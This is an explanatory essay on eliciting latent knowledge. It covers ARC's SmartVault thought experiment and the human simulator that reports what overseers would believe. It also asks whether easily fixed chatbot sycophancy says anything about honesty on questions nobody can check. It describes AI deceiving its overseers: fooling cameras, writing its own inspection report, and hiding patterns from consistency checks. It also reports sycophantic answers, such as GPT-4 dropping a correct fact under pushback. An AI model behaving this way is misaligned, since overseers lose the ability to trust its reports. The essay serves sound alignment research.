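# What easily fixed sycophancy implies for worst-case research on eliciting latent knowledge

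## Eliciting latent knowledge, the human simulator and sycophancy

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, including on matters its overseers cannot verify. The knowledge is latent in that the model uses it without stating it. For example, a model that forecasts rain well probably represents air pressure internally, even if it outputs only the chance of rain. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. They credit other researchers with describing closely related problems over the preceding decade.

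Sycophancy is a more familiar problem. A sycophantic chatbot may praise a weak essay, or drop a correct answer because the user objected. This resembles the failure that ELK research tries to prevent, and developers have often reduced sycophancy with little effort. Whether that success is relevant to the harder problem of ELK depends on how similar the two failures are.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI works it. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge how good the outcome looks in predicted footage, and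 a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through possible action sequences and picks the one whose footage gets the highest predicted rating.

Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but for many the owner has only the final camera image to go on. A plan that stops the thief can then earn the same rating as one that lets the thief take the diamond while the camera still shows a diamond on its pedestal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling on a blog, the simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human observer marks the run a success, and training pushes the AI toward helping thieves tape photographs to cameras.

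More cameras would help, at least for a time, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once. They count a human inspector as another sensor. In the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

To forecast that the picture will stay steady after the thief has gone, the predictor has to take the photograph into account somewhere in its computation. The designers' preferred solution is therefore to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and rejects the plan if the answer is no. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra, one of its three authors, explained that the robber may use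 technology beyond human comprehension, as long as a person can grasp that the diamond is gone.

Nobody has a precise definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues work without one by considering only blatant failures. In these, the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about some concrete fact, and knows better. The model most likely knows better when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

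### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use questions that people can answer with confidence. Designers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that its actions are easy to follow, and have people label what happened. The weak AI might sometimes interfere with the camera, but clumsily enough that anyone watching would notice. These questions are checkable, meaning that the people supervising the training can judge the answers correctly, with or without AI help. A question is uncheckable if the model can answer it but its supervisors cannot judge the answer. The designers train on checkable questions and hope that the reporter's honesty carries over to uncheckable ones.

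Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. One is the direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into the matching category. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and reports that conclusion.

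Put one question to both reporters, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", in three situations:

| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | What a person would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door turns the thief away | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens in plain view | A hand, then a photograph | No | No | No |
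| The thief steals the diamond and feeds the camera a false image that nobody could detect | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with trustworthy labels, and there the reporters agree. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers depart from the labels. If people label a thousand such clips without a mistake, both reporters reach the same loss. If they mislabel three, the human simulator repeats the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator has a higher loss because it answers those three correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside, because they think supervisors have plausible ways to nearly eliminate them and because the difficulty remains without them.

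When the two reporters score equally, the result depends on which one the training procedure happens to find more easily. Cotra gave an example of such a tie in a September 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. People are shown several red objects of one shape, called "thneebs", and then asked whether the thneeb is an object of that shape in another color or a red object of another shape. They tend to go by shape, while neural networks usually go by color, which fits the examples equally well. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues say that it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider that uncertainty reason enough to look for a better method. They pursue worst-case research, which seeks a method that yields honest reports however the model works internally, because they fear that a method fitted to present systems could fail soon after systems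 surpass their overseers.

Better-informed supervisors do not solve the problem by themselves. If AI assistants help people understand more of what the vault is doing, people can check more questions and give better labels, but the reporter can then simulate a person who has that help. Christiano and colleagues also call this stronger version a "human simulator". It still gives the wrong answer wherever the predictor relies on something that even the assisted person has missed.

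### How a chatbot learns to answer

The SmartVault is imaginary, but people have observed something like its failure in language models, which developers usually build in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. This training does not reward truth as such. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that, when asked what happens if you break a mirror, answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because that is how such passages tend to end. The blog conjectures that the same model would call the belief a superstition if asked whether it was true.

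Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to imitate chosen example responses, so that it behaves like an assistant instead of merely continuing text. The plan for the SmartVault reporter is much the same, in that supervisors supply answers they trust and the reporter learns to reproduce them.

Preference training moves a model toward responses that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the common version, workers compare several responses to the same request and pick the one they like best. Developers fit a preference model to those choices, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the chatbot produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Workers can pick only what seems good to them, so a persuasive wrong answer may beat a correct one.

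### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user at the expense of accuracy or candor. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports a typical exchange with GPT-4. A user asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly named China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologized, cited United Nations food statistics, and named India. When the user asked for a final answer, it named India again.

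The user had expressed doubt but offered no evidence, which matters for whether the response was sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives some cue about a belief, preference or self-image, the model shifts toward the cue, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, nor does agreeing with a user who is right or changing position in response to a good argument. The rice exchange meets all three conditions.

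Such a case resembles a human simulator because the model can produce the right answer but instead says what the person believes. Some studies have checked for this ability. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis while crediting the poem to someone else. The assistants often went along with the false attribution, and one discussed a poem by John Donne as the work of Sylvia Plath. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count agreement as sycophantic only where the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, agreeing is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have said 6. The researchers also compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, when it agreed with true claims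 and when it agreed with false ones. In the middle layers of one model, Qwen3-30B, a simple linear measure separated the two almost perfectly, although the responses can look identical. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Wang and colleagues as showing that the correct answer is often present inside the model, and that a preference for agreement suppresses it.

This evidence comes largely from arithmetic and simple facts, where it is easy to establish what a model knows. On harder questions a model may be unsure, and then a user's opinion is a reason to reconsider, though a weak one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that how much a model should defer is a nuanced question.

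The resemblance is looser in two respects. First, the sycophant's user has usually stated the belief, or at least made it plain, whereas the human simulator has to work out what a person would think from the evidence that person can see. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found almost no sycophancy when users put a claim to a model as a question. When users asserted the same claim, scores assigned by another language model rose by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale. A user can therefore often avoid sycophantic answers by asking neutrally. Neutral wording would not help with a human simulator, which would give the same false report to an owner with no opinion about the diamond. Some sycophancy does require the model to infer what the user would like to hear, however. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests, which need a stated belief and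 a known correct answer, miss the ways in which models affirm a user's self-image or unspoken assumptions, and they found high rates of this across 11 models.

The other difference is that a third party can check the answer. The user who doubted China's rice harvest was wrong, but the researchers had the correct answer and anyone else could have looked it up. Supervisors can therefore recognize the bad response and mark it down or write a better one for the model to imitate. For the SmartVault's third row, no one can recognize the bad response or write the correcting example. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made a related point in a 2025 post, in which its researchers judged work on honesty and lie detection most critical where humans cannot verify correctness themselves, such as in audits for hidden goals.

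So developers know the right answers in the cases where they can see and measure sycophancy. On one view, fixing it there shows that honesty trained on checkable questions tends to spread to the rest; on another, it shows little about questions that nobody can check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay whose writer is broadly positive about how current models behave, argues that alignment would be a relatively easy problem if it required only training away easily detected misbehavior. Worst-case research is for the possibility that alignment is harder than that, but it takes time from people who could be working on the models already in use. If such a visible failure is easy to fix, should fewer of them work on the worst case?

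## The theoretical argument for preparing for the worst case

The argument for worst-case research comes from theoretical work, without experiments. For each training method they considered, Christiano and colleagues looked for an imaginable system on which the method would produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator, and they found one every time. Judging what this means for a sycophantic chatbot requires understanding how the methods fail on these imagined systems.

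### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their procedure as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who answers with a test case describing how the predictor and the human supervisors might reason. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may ask for more detail or object that the case is implausible or contradicts itself. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

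The breaker wins only by describing a case where the strategy fails blatantly, but the case does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues hope to find either a strategy that survives every case they can think of, which would then be ready for experiments, or a case that defeats every strategy, which would cast doubt on whether ELK is possible.

In their standard test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which, and how strongly. The variables can range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. Given the early footage and the planned actions, the predictor works out how probable the values of all the other variables are and uses them to predict the rest of the video. The supervisors also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. A direct translator converts the values in the predictor's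 net into values in the human net. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and fills in the rest of the human net by reasoning as a person would.

### Better labels

These two reporters do equally well in training on easy questions, because people label only clips they understand. The builder therefore looks for labels that are right even where an observer would be wrong.

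Such labels can come from the person who made the plan. Suppose an operator runs the vault, tries to fool an observer, and afterwards labels the clip. Say the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this clip wrong, so training penalizes it.

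The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can with human concepts, like an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also answers wrongly, so the reporters tie again. Their answers differ once the vault's AI exploits something that no person knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

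The builder can try to close that gap in knowledge with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. AI assistants would run experiments, find arguments and explain the results, and the operator could then devise and label tampering that no unaided person would have thought of. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and effective. They object that gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, may reach some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might well cost much more to train. They want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training, so that nobody has an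 economic reason to skip it. Within that budget, even the best-informed people may know less than the predictor, and the breaker's reporter can simulate those people.

Finally, people might use what gradient descent has found. Imitative generalization, a speculative method, searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people, helped by AI, predict the videos best. People who adopted the new net could recognize and label tampering that they would never have understood through ordinary science on the same budget.

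But the best net for predicting videos may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of categories a person or model uses to describe the world. An AI might track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast how a society will change using principles that don't refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier differences, where the model's internal quantities match no concept a person would recognize. People who adopted such a net could predict the camera image very well and still not know how to answer the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

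Christiano and colleagues do not consider this hopeless. They compare it to receiving the program that runs our universe from aliens who simulate it. People might need only a few years to work out which parts of the program correspond to everyday objects, far less time than they would need to discover its rules themselves. But nobody has yet described a general way to recognize the right correspondence, and a reporter trained to find one may again end up simulating the people who judge it.

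### Penalties on the human simulator

Since both reporters match the better labels equally well, the builder turns to how each reporter computes its answers. A regularizer is a penalty added to the training loss, so training should settle on the reporter with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a recipe for finding each human concept inside the predictor. But the translator may grow as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their example, people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. The translator has to store the complete cell pattern of every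 object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity favors the simulator.

Penalizing computation time gives the builder a better chance, because the simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, the lookup may take longer than the reasoning. Questions that require practically impossible reasoning, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, wouldn't help the translator, because it couldn't answer them either. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that well-chosen training questions would make the simulator's work hard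 enough to favor the translator, and they find this direction more hopeful than their earlier ones.

Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late, such as the predicted video, which comes last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rip, which affects what people will see. The breaker responds with a case where this order is reversed. A very competent thief corrupts the camera beforehand and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is corrupted, the predictor can tell that people won't believe a theft happened, but it can't yet tell whether one will. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it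 finds that either the diamond or people's belief in its safety is secure will answer sooner than the translator, so the penalty favors it.

The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalize suspicious patterns. Suppose some of the vault's plans read one location in memory over and over. The predictor knows that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time, and it gives the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. People notice the repeated reading but miss its importance, so they put both chances at 1%. The footage then shows a safe diamond about half the time, and people who see it think a successful vault and a corrupted camera are equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore reports a safe diamond in about 25% of cases and a corrupted camera in another 25%, but almost never both. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the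 time. The translator's reports of the two are unrelated, so they don't show this pattern.

To escape this check, the breaker's reporter starts from simulated human beliefs, looks for patterns that would reveal the simulation, and adjusts its answers to hide them. This requires information about where people are mistaken, which a model twice the size of the human model might supply with far less computation than translating from a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some consistency check would favor the translator.

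### Mistaken labels

A working penalty would also help with mistakes in the labels, which otherwise favor the simulator because it copies them. Suppose training picks the reporter with the lowest sum of label loss and λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator then wins if

λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > translator's label loss − simulator's label loss.

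The right-hand side is what the simulator gains by copying mistakes. With no penalty, the left-hand side is zero, and a single mistake that the simulator can copy is enough for training to favor the simulator. With a penalty that favors the translator, training can tolerate some errors, and Christiano and colleagues list ways to keep them rare. Developers could penalize only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, have an AI critic point out how a confident label might be wrong, and recheck or discard the few examples that most influence the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough for training, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. Other researchers consider labeling errors the core obstacle.

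In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training can produce the simulator whether or not the labels contain mistakes. They describe the AI's environment as a diagram of causes and effects, let feedback depend only on what the developers can observe, and define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. They show that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system learns to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. In one example, engineers label snippets of code without error. An AI could learn from these labels to report whether code is correct or whether an engineer would think so, and the two differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

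The theorem about perfect feedback applies to any training strategy that does not favor one system over another when both perform equally well in training. Penalties like those above are meant to favor some of these systems over others, so the theorem does not rule them out. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the danger does not depend on ontology mismatch. Mismatch makes matters worse mainly by weakening the remedies.

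### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. A strategy could win without solving the problem, but it had to handle every counterexample published so far. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none above $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The winning proposals therefore exposed gaps in ARC's list of counterexamples, which ARC then filled with new ones. ARC found that most entries explored ideas it had already considered.

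Several of the winning ideas, and ARC's answers to them, were these:

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How a dishonest reporter gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True reports carry useful information in a simple form | It hides information in details that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Let the reporter see only a few of the predictor's activations | The simulator needs the video, the translator only the relevant facts | Fewer activations may settle what people will believe than settle what is true |
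| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression could discard what the simulator needs | The shortest summary may itself be a summary of human beliefs |
| Change the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then check its other answers | The translator's answers should change in a sensible way | It detects the change and simulates what a person would say about the altered scene |

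Another winning proposal would require the reporter to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should not abruptly change its answers. For example, a thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth try the screen goes up between two frames. The translator reports theft every time, while the simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. ARC objects that two states can be close inside the predictor without being close in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentence but greatly changes what it describes.

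Some entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. For a weak predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. ARC notes that this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will remain so. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point starts using a second, quite different way of forecasting. The reporter then needs a whole new translation for that part, and simulating a person may be simpler. The reporter could end up translating some of the predictor's knowledge and simulating people for the rest.

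Other contestants proposed training on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC replied that the model might extrapolate only to a somewhat better evaluator, who can still be fooled. If designers tag each judgment with the evaluator's quality, the model may behave badly when given a tag that never occurred in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has since proposed a similar plan, which is to train a language model under oversight of varying quality and then, in deployment, ask for behavior suited to an ideal evaluator. The method may well improve present models, but it would fail in ARC's worst case for the same reason.

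### Why work on the worst case

Christiano and colleagues at ARC prepare for the worst case mainly because they fear that, once a method broke down, nobody would have time to develop another. Any method that relies on people catching the AI out would stop working as AI overtakes them in the relevant fields, and fast progress would leave less time to replace it. Warnings could also come late, because experimenters can't easily study undetectable tampering in models too weak to carry it out, and once models are strong enough, the need for a solution may already be urgent.

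Christiano and colleagues also believe that the work goes faster on paper, because researchers can think through many strategies in the time it takes to implement and test one. They suggest that a method for the worst case may even be easier to find than one that merely works in practice, since they can try it on very simple examples. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that theory of this kind gets too little feedback to make progress. They reply that they use only strategies and counterexamples they believe they could make precise, and count it as a failure when they can't.

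Christiano gave only about even odds that a worst-case solution exists, but the search for one could be useful even if it does not fully succeed. It would indicate which failures to look for in experiments and which penalties to try. If they had to act with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that ELK remains partly unsolved but argues that its safety guarantees do not require a full solution.

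### What a counterexample can establish

A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how often training would go wrong. ARC wrote in its contest announcement that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback has the same limit, since it proves only that training may produce the simulator.

Results on sycophancy can therefore neither refute nor confirm the counterexamples. In the case of the user who doubted that China grew the most rice in 2020, supervisors know that the answer is China and train the model to keep to it. A direct translator would pass this training, but so would a human simulator, because it simulates the supervisors, who believe the right answer. A failed fix would not have confirmed ARC's worry either, because the cause could have been careless labels or too little training, neither of which has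 anything to do with questions that nobody can check.

Evidence can still bear on how likely the failure is, and the contest rules make that evidence easier to identify. The hardest case on ARC's list combines several conditions. Translation must be extremely complex, while simulating human reasoning takes little compute. The predictor must be enormous but have a short description, and it must sometimes be able to predict what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Undetectable tampering must have no recognizable resemblance to the detectable kind. Each condition defeats some strategy, which may work on real systems that lack that condition. Every round of the game adds to what the breaker has to assume, which can only make the complete case less probable. The conditions could easily occur together, though, because several would follow if the predictor were far larger and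 stranger than a human mind.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI will understand basic physics differently from people, and they admit that one of their examples is unrealistic. They think language models might mostly use human concepts, but also that models might become less comprehensible as they surpass people. Experiments could shift these opinions in either direction.

One objection is that language models do not resemble the predictor in the test case. A chatbot is not one large Bayes net. It probably uses a mix of rough heuristics and something like deduction, and it learned much of what it knows from human writing. Christiano and colleagues raise the point about Bayes nets themselves. They reply that a real model probably does some Bayes-net reasoning among other things, and that it would be strange if a method that works on messy systems failed on a tidy one. They expect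 messiness to make honest reporting harder, if anything, although it might delay the problem until models are larger.

This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails the simple case when nobody can explain why it works elsewhere, but a weaker reason to set the method aside. Because a language model learned from human text, it may represent human concepts in a form that is easy to translate, and a training method could rely on that. The method might succeed on every language model now in use and still fail on ARC's predictor. A developer would have good reason to use it, but might not notice when a later model no longer represented human concepts in that form.

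## Two readings of an easy fix for sycophancy

An optimist thinks an easy fix for sycophancy suggests that honesty generalizes to questions we can't check, while a skeptic thinks it shows little about honesty on those questions. Nobody seems to have set out either argument in full, so the versions below are reconstructions. They combine claims that several people made separately, often in online discussions and sometimes about problems other than sycophancy.

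### The optimistic reading

The optimistic reading has four premises:

1. Pretraining leaves a model with many ways of answering, and one of them is honest.
2. Later training mostly selects among these ways of answering, so a moderate amount of decent feedback is enough to make the honest one dominant.
3. Once the honest way of answering is dominant, it also governs the answers to uncheckable questions.
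4. Successes count as evidence just as failures do, and an easy fix for sycophancy is a success.

The conclusion is that an easy fix should make people more confident that models will answer honestly where nobody can check.

Experiments give some support to the claim about pretraining. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's activations that track truth without using labels for which statements are true. It concludes that models often have the relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. The optimistic reading needs slightly more, because a model could have the knowledge without already having a habit of reporting it.

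A researcher at Anthropic, speaking for himself in a December 2025 talk, gave a reason to expect such habits. He contrasted training with natural selection, which could not make animals care about reproductive fitness itself because they had no concept of it. A model pretrained on human writing already represents human concepts such as goodness and badness, and training can build on them. He was tentative about how far this goes, and thought it plausible that models would still end up with some strange motives.

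The fullest defense of the idea that training selects among behaviors a model already has comes from a forum debate about OpenAI's "confessions", a method that trains a model to report honestly on how it did a task. One participant dismissed the method as mostly rediscovering the starting point of ARC's contest. Another replied that the SmartVault story assumes training creates an AI's behavior almost from nothing, which doesn't fit language models. People paid to rate AI answers complain of incomplete instructions, little training and not enough time. If models learned all their behavior from such feedback, they should behave far worse than they do.

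According to this participant, a pretrained model can already imitate many personas, including a deceitful one and an honest one. Feedback strengthens some personas and weakens others. A few badly judged runs of the vault might strengthen a persona that fools the owner, but the persona that guards the diamond would stay dominant if it gained more from all the other runs. An honest persona might also become linked to so much of the model's processing that a few bad labels could not remove it. The participant called this a reasonable possibility, not a proof, and knew the ELK report only through Astral Codex Ten's retelling.

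The premise about successes also comes from the Anthropic researcher's talk. Many people had grown more worried about AI after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically under the name Sydney. He argued that they should then grow less worried when later chatbots did not behave that way, and he complained that some people learn from failures of alignment but not from the ways it has been easy. The reading's extension of this argument to sycophancy, and from there to questions whose answers can't be checked, is a reconstruction.

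He also made a point that helps the optimist. An AI that generalizes imperfectly will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but these need not be the inputs that matter, and the strange behavior need not be dangerous. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes on pictures designed to fool them and still work well on most others. This is reassuring when the unfamiliar inputs arrive by chance, but less so for the SmartVault, because if the reporter wrongly answers "safe" for even a few plans, the search for the best-rated plan may well find them.

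### Noise and bias

In the confessions debate, an opponent who had entered ARC's contest objected that the defense confuses noisy labels with biased ones. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and get 50 wrong. If the mistakes are unpredictable slips, such as clicking the wrong button, the direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels. So does the human simulator, because it predicts what a person would conclude and can't predict when they will slip. If the mistakes instead come from a false camera image that fools the raters, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator still misses 50. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about mistaken labels depends on the same distinction, since it covers mistakes that follow a learnable pattern.

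The opponent said that language models withstand noise well but pick up biases. Some gave more sympathetic relationship advice when a message mentioned a boyfriend than when it mentioned a girlfriend. If training rewarded good advice 80% of the time and an exact imitation of a typical Reddit user every time, it would favor the imitation.

In a simplified model with invented numbers, training adjusts the weights of two personas, one that translates and one that simulates. Labels that both would match leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. Each mistake that only the simulator would copy halves the ratio of the translator's weight to the simulator's. A translator that starts with 1,000 times the simulator's weight falls behind after ten such mistakes, because ten halvings divide the ratio by 1,024. If the two start with equal weights, one mistake puts the simulator ahead. The optimist therefore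 needs a large head start for the translator, very few systematic mistakes, or both.

The opponent saw arguments on each side about which persona starts ahead. Developers train for good behavior in general, which includes telling the truth. But they rarely train a model to examine its own activations and report on them, whereas pretraining consists largely of predicting what a person would say next. The opponent expected honesty to get worse as developers scaled the method up, and to become harder to check as it got worse.

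Another participant thought that designers could handicap the simulator by varying the conditions. If the model can't predict exactly what the evaluators can see or how they will judge it, a simulator has to guess, and it loses reward whenever it guesses wrong. An honest reporter doesn't need those predictions. This could help where evaluators have sources of information that the model can't predict. It would help less with an ordinary chatbot, whose raters mostly judge the text in front of them, which the model also has.

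The direct translator and a simulator of the raters would both pass training against sycophancy, so in this calculation the training strengthens both at the expense of personas that yield to the user. An easy fix then shows that a persona willing to contradict the user was readily available, which supports the first two premises of the optimistic reading. It does not show whether the training strengthened the translator more than the simulator.

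### The skeptical reading

The skeptical reading also has four premises:

1. Raters who know what to look for can recognize ordinary sycophancy.
2. Training on human feedback can remove failures that raters recognize, and breaks down mainly on those they can't recognize even with AI help.
3. A model that simulates its raters would pass training against sycophancy.
4. An easy fix is therefore likely whether or not honesty carries over to uncheckable questions.

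The conclusion is that an easy fix says little about ELK.

The premises about raters come from a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, under Nina Rimsky's 2023 post *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Rimsky had tested a chat version of Meta's open model Llama 2 with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen vector to its internal activations. Alex Turner, another researcher, commented that steering seemed to reduce sycophancy beyond whatever Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Greenblatt doubted that the result showed much about what fine-tuning could do. He guessed that Meta hadn't bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that it would go away if someone did.

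Asked to explain the guess, he said developers would tell raters to avoid sycophancy, show them a few good and bad responses, and train the model on prompts where sycophancy is likely. He expected this to mostly eliminate sycophancy as measured by the kind of test Rimsky used, since ordinary people can easily recognize it. The important failures of human feedback, he wrote, happen when raters "(AI assisted)" can't correctly identify bad outputs. He added that his argument did not show that people could catch subtle sycophancy, which the test hardly contained. He wanted anyone claiming a failure of human feedback to show that raters with AI help miss the bad behavior, and that simple countermeasures, such as telling them to look out for it, don't solve the problem.

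Turner and his collaborators later found that fine-tuning and steering each reduced rated sycophancy to a very low level, as Greenblatt had expected for fine-tuning. Greenblatt then said his core claim was that blatant sycophancy of this kind is easy to remove in practice. He said he would be more interested in studying generalization where oversight is difficult and a weak supervisor's mistakes would make the model behave worse. His comment does not mention ELK or predict how a model would answer where raters fail. He therefore supplies the first two premises of the skeptical reading, but not its conclusion about ELK.

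Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for something closer to that conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks researchers have so far met only the easy version of problems such as rewarding the wrong behavior or training a model into a harmful persona, because people could readily verify that the behavior was bad. He argues that success with these verifiable failures is weak evidence about failures developers can't verify. He still puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% in each future scenario he describes.

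One critic replied that harmful personas come from human-written text and are therefore human-level, so they will probably keep misbehaving in ways that people can verify. Pretraining data contains no examples of a real superintelligence misbehaving. Hubinger answered that developers will train future models to be much more capable, and that different personas will fit those models. He took the cartoonish quality of current examples as a sign that this shift had barely begun.

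Hubinger observes that all the failures met so far were easy to verify. People can only list failures they have recognized, though, so the list would look much the same whether subtle failures were common or absent. The observation shows that failures that are hard to verify remain untested, but not that they exist. Developers could learn more by rechecking old answers with better tools and counting the mistakes that earlier raters missed.

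The premise about simulation comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose human simulator can model a better-informed person as well as an ordinary one. Training against sycophancy might therefore only change whose beliefs the model reports, from the user's to a careful rater's. The model's answers would then look honest on every question that people can check.

### Two kinds of optimism

Someone who accepts the skeptical reading can still be hopeful about alignment, because there are two grounds for hope. One is optimism about generalization, the view that honesty trained on checkable questions will carry over to uncheckable ones. The other is optimism about scalable oversight, the view that AI help will let people check all but a few important questions, so it will matter little whether honesty carries over.

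Christiano and colleagues describe two similar beliefs among people who expect alignment to work out in practice. Some think ELK will prove easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, because the obvious training method will generalize or because some other practical method will reveal what the model knows. Others accept that ELK will eventually be a problem for superintelligent systems, but think developers can first train weaker AIs on tasks that people can break into understandable pieces, then use those AIs to help find a lasting solution. Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who expected ELK to be a real problem but was content never to solve it. Leaving it unsolved would mean trusting AIs to build a complicated factory in Tanzania when no person could tell whether it was making drones to kill everyone.

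The names for the two kinds of optimism come from a 2021 exchange about experiments Christiano proposed to test whether honesty generalizes. A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and suggested that such a result would count against optimism about generalization but not against optimism about scalable oversight. Christiano agreed. He said he usually had scalable oversight in mind, but it seemed inadequate in some cases, and he wanted to know whether an approach could keep working indefinitely as AI improved.

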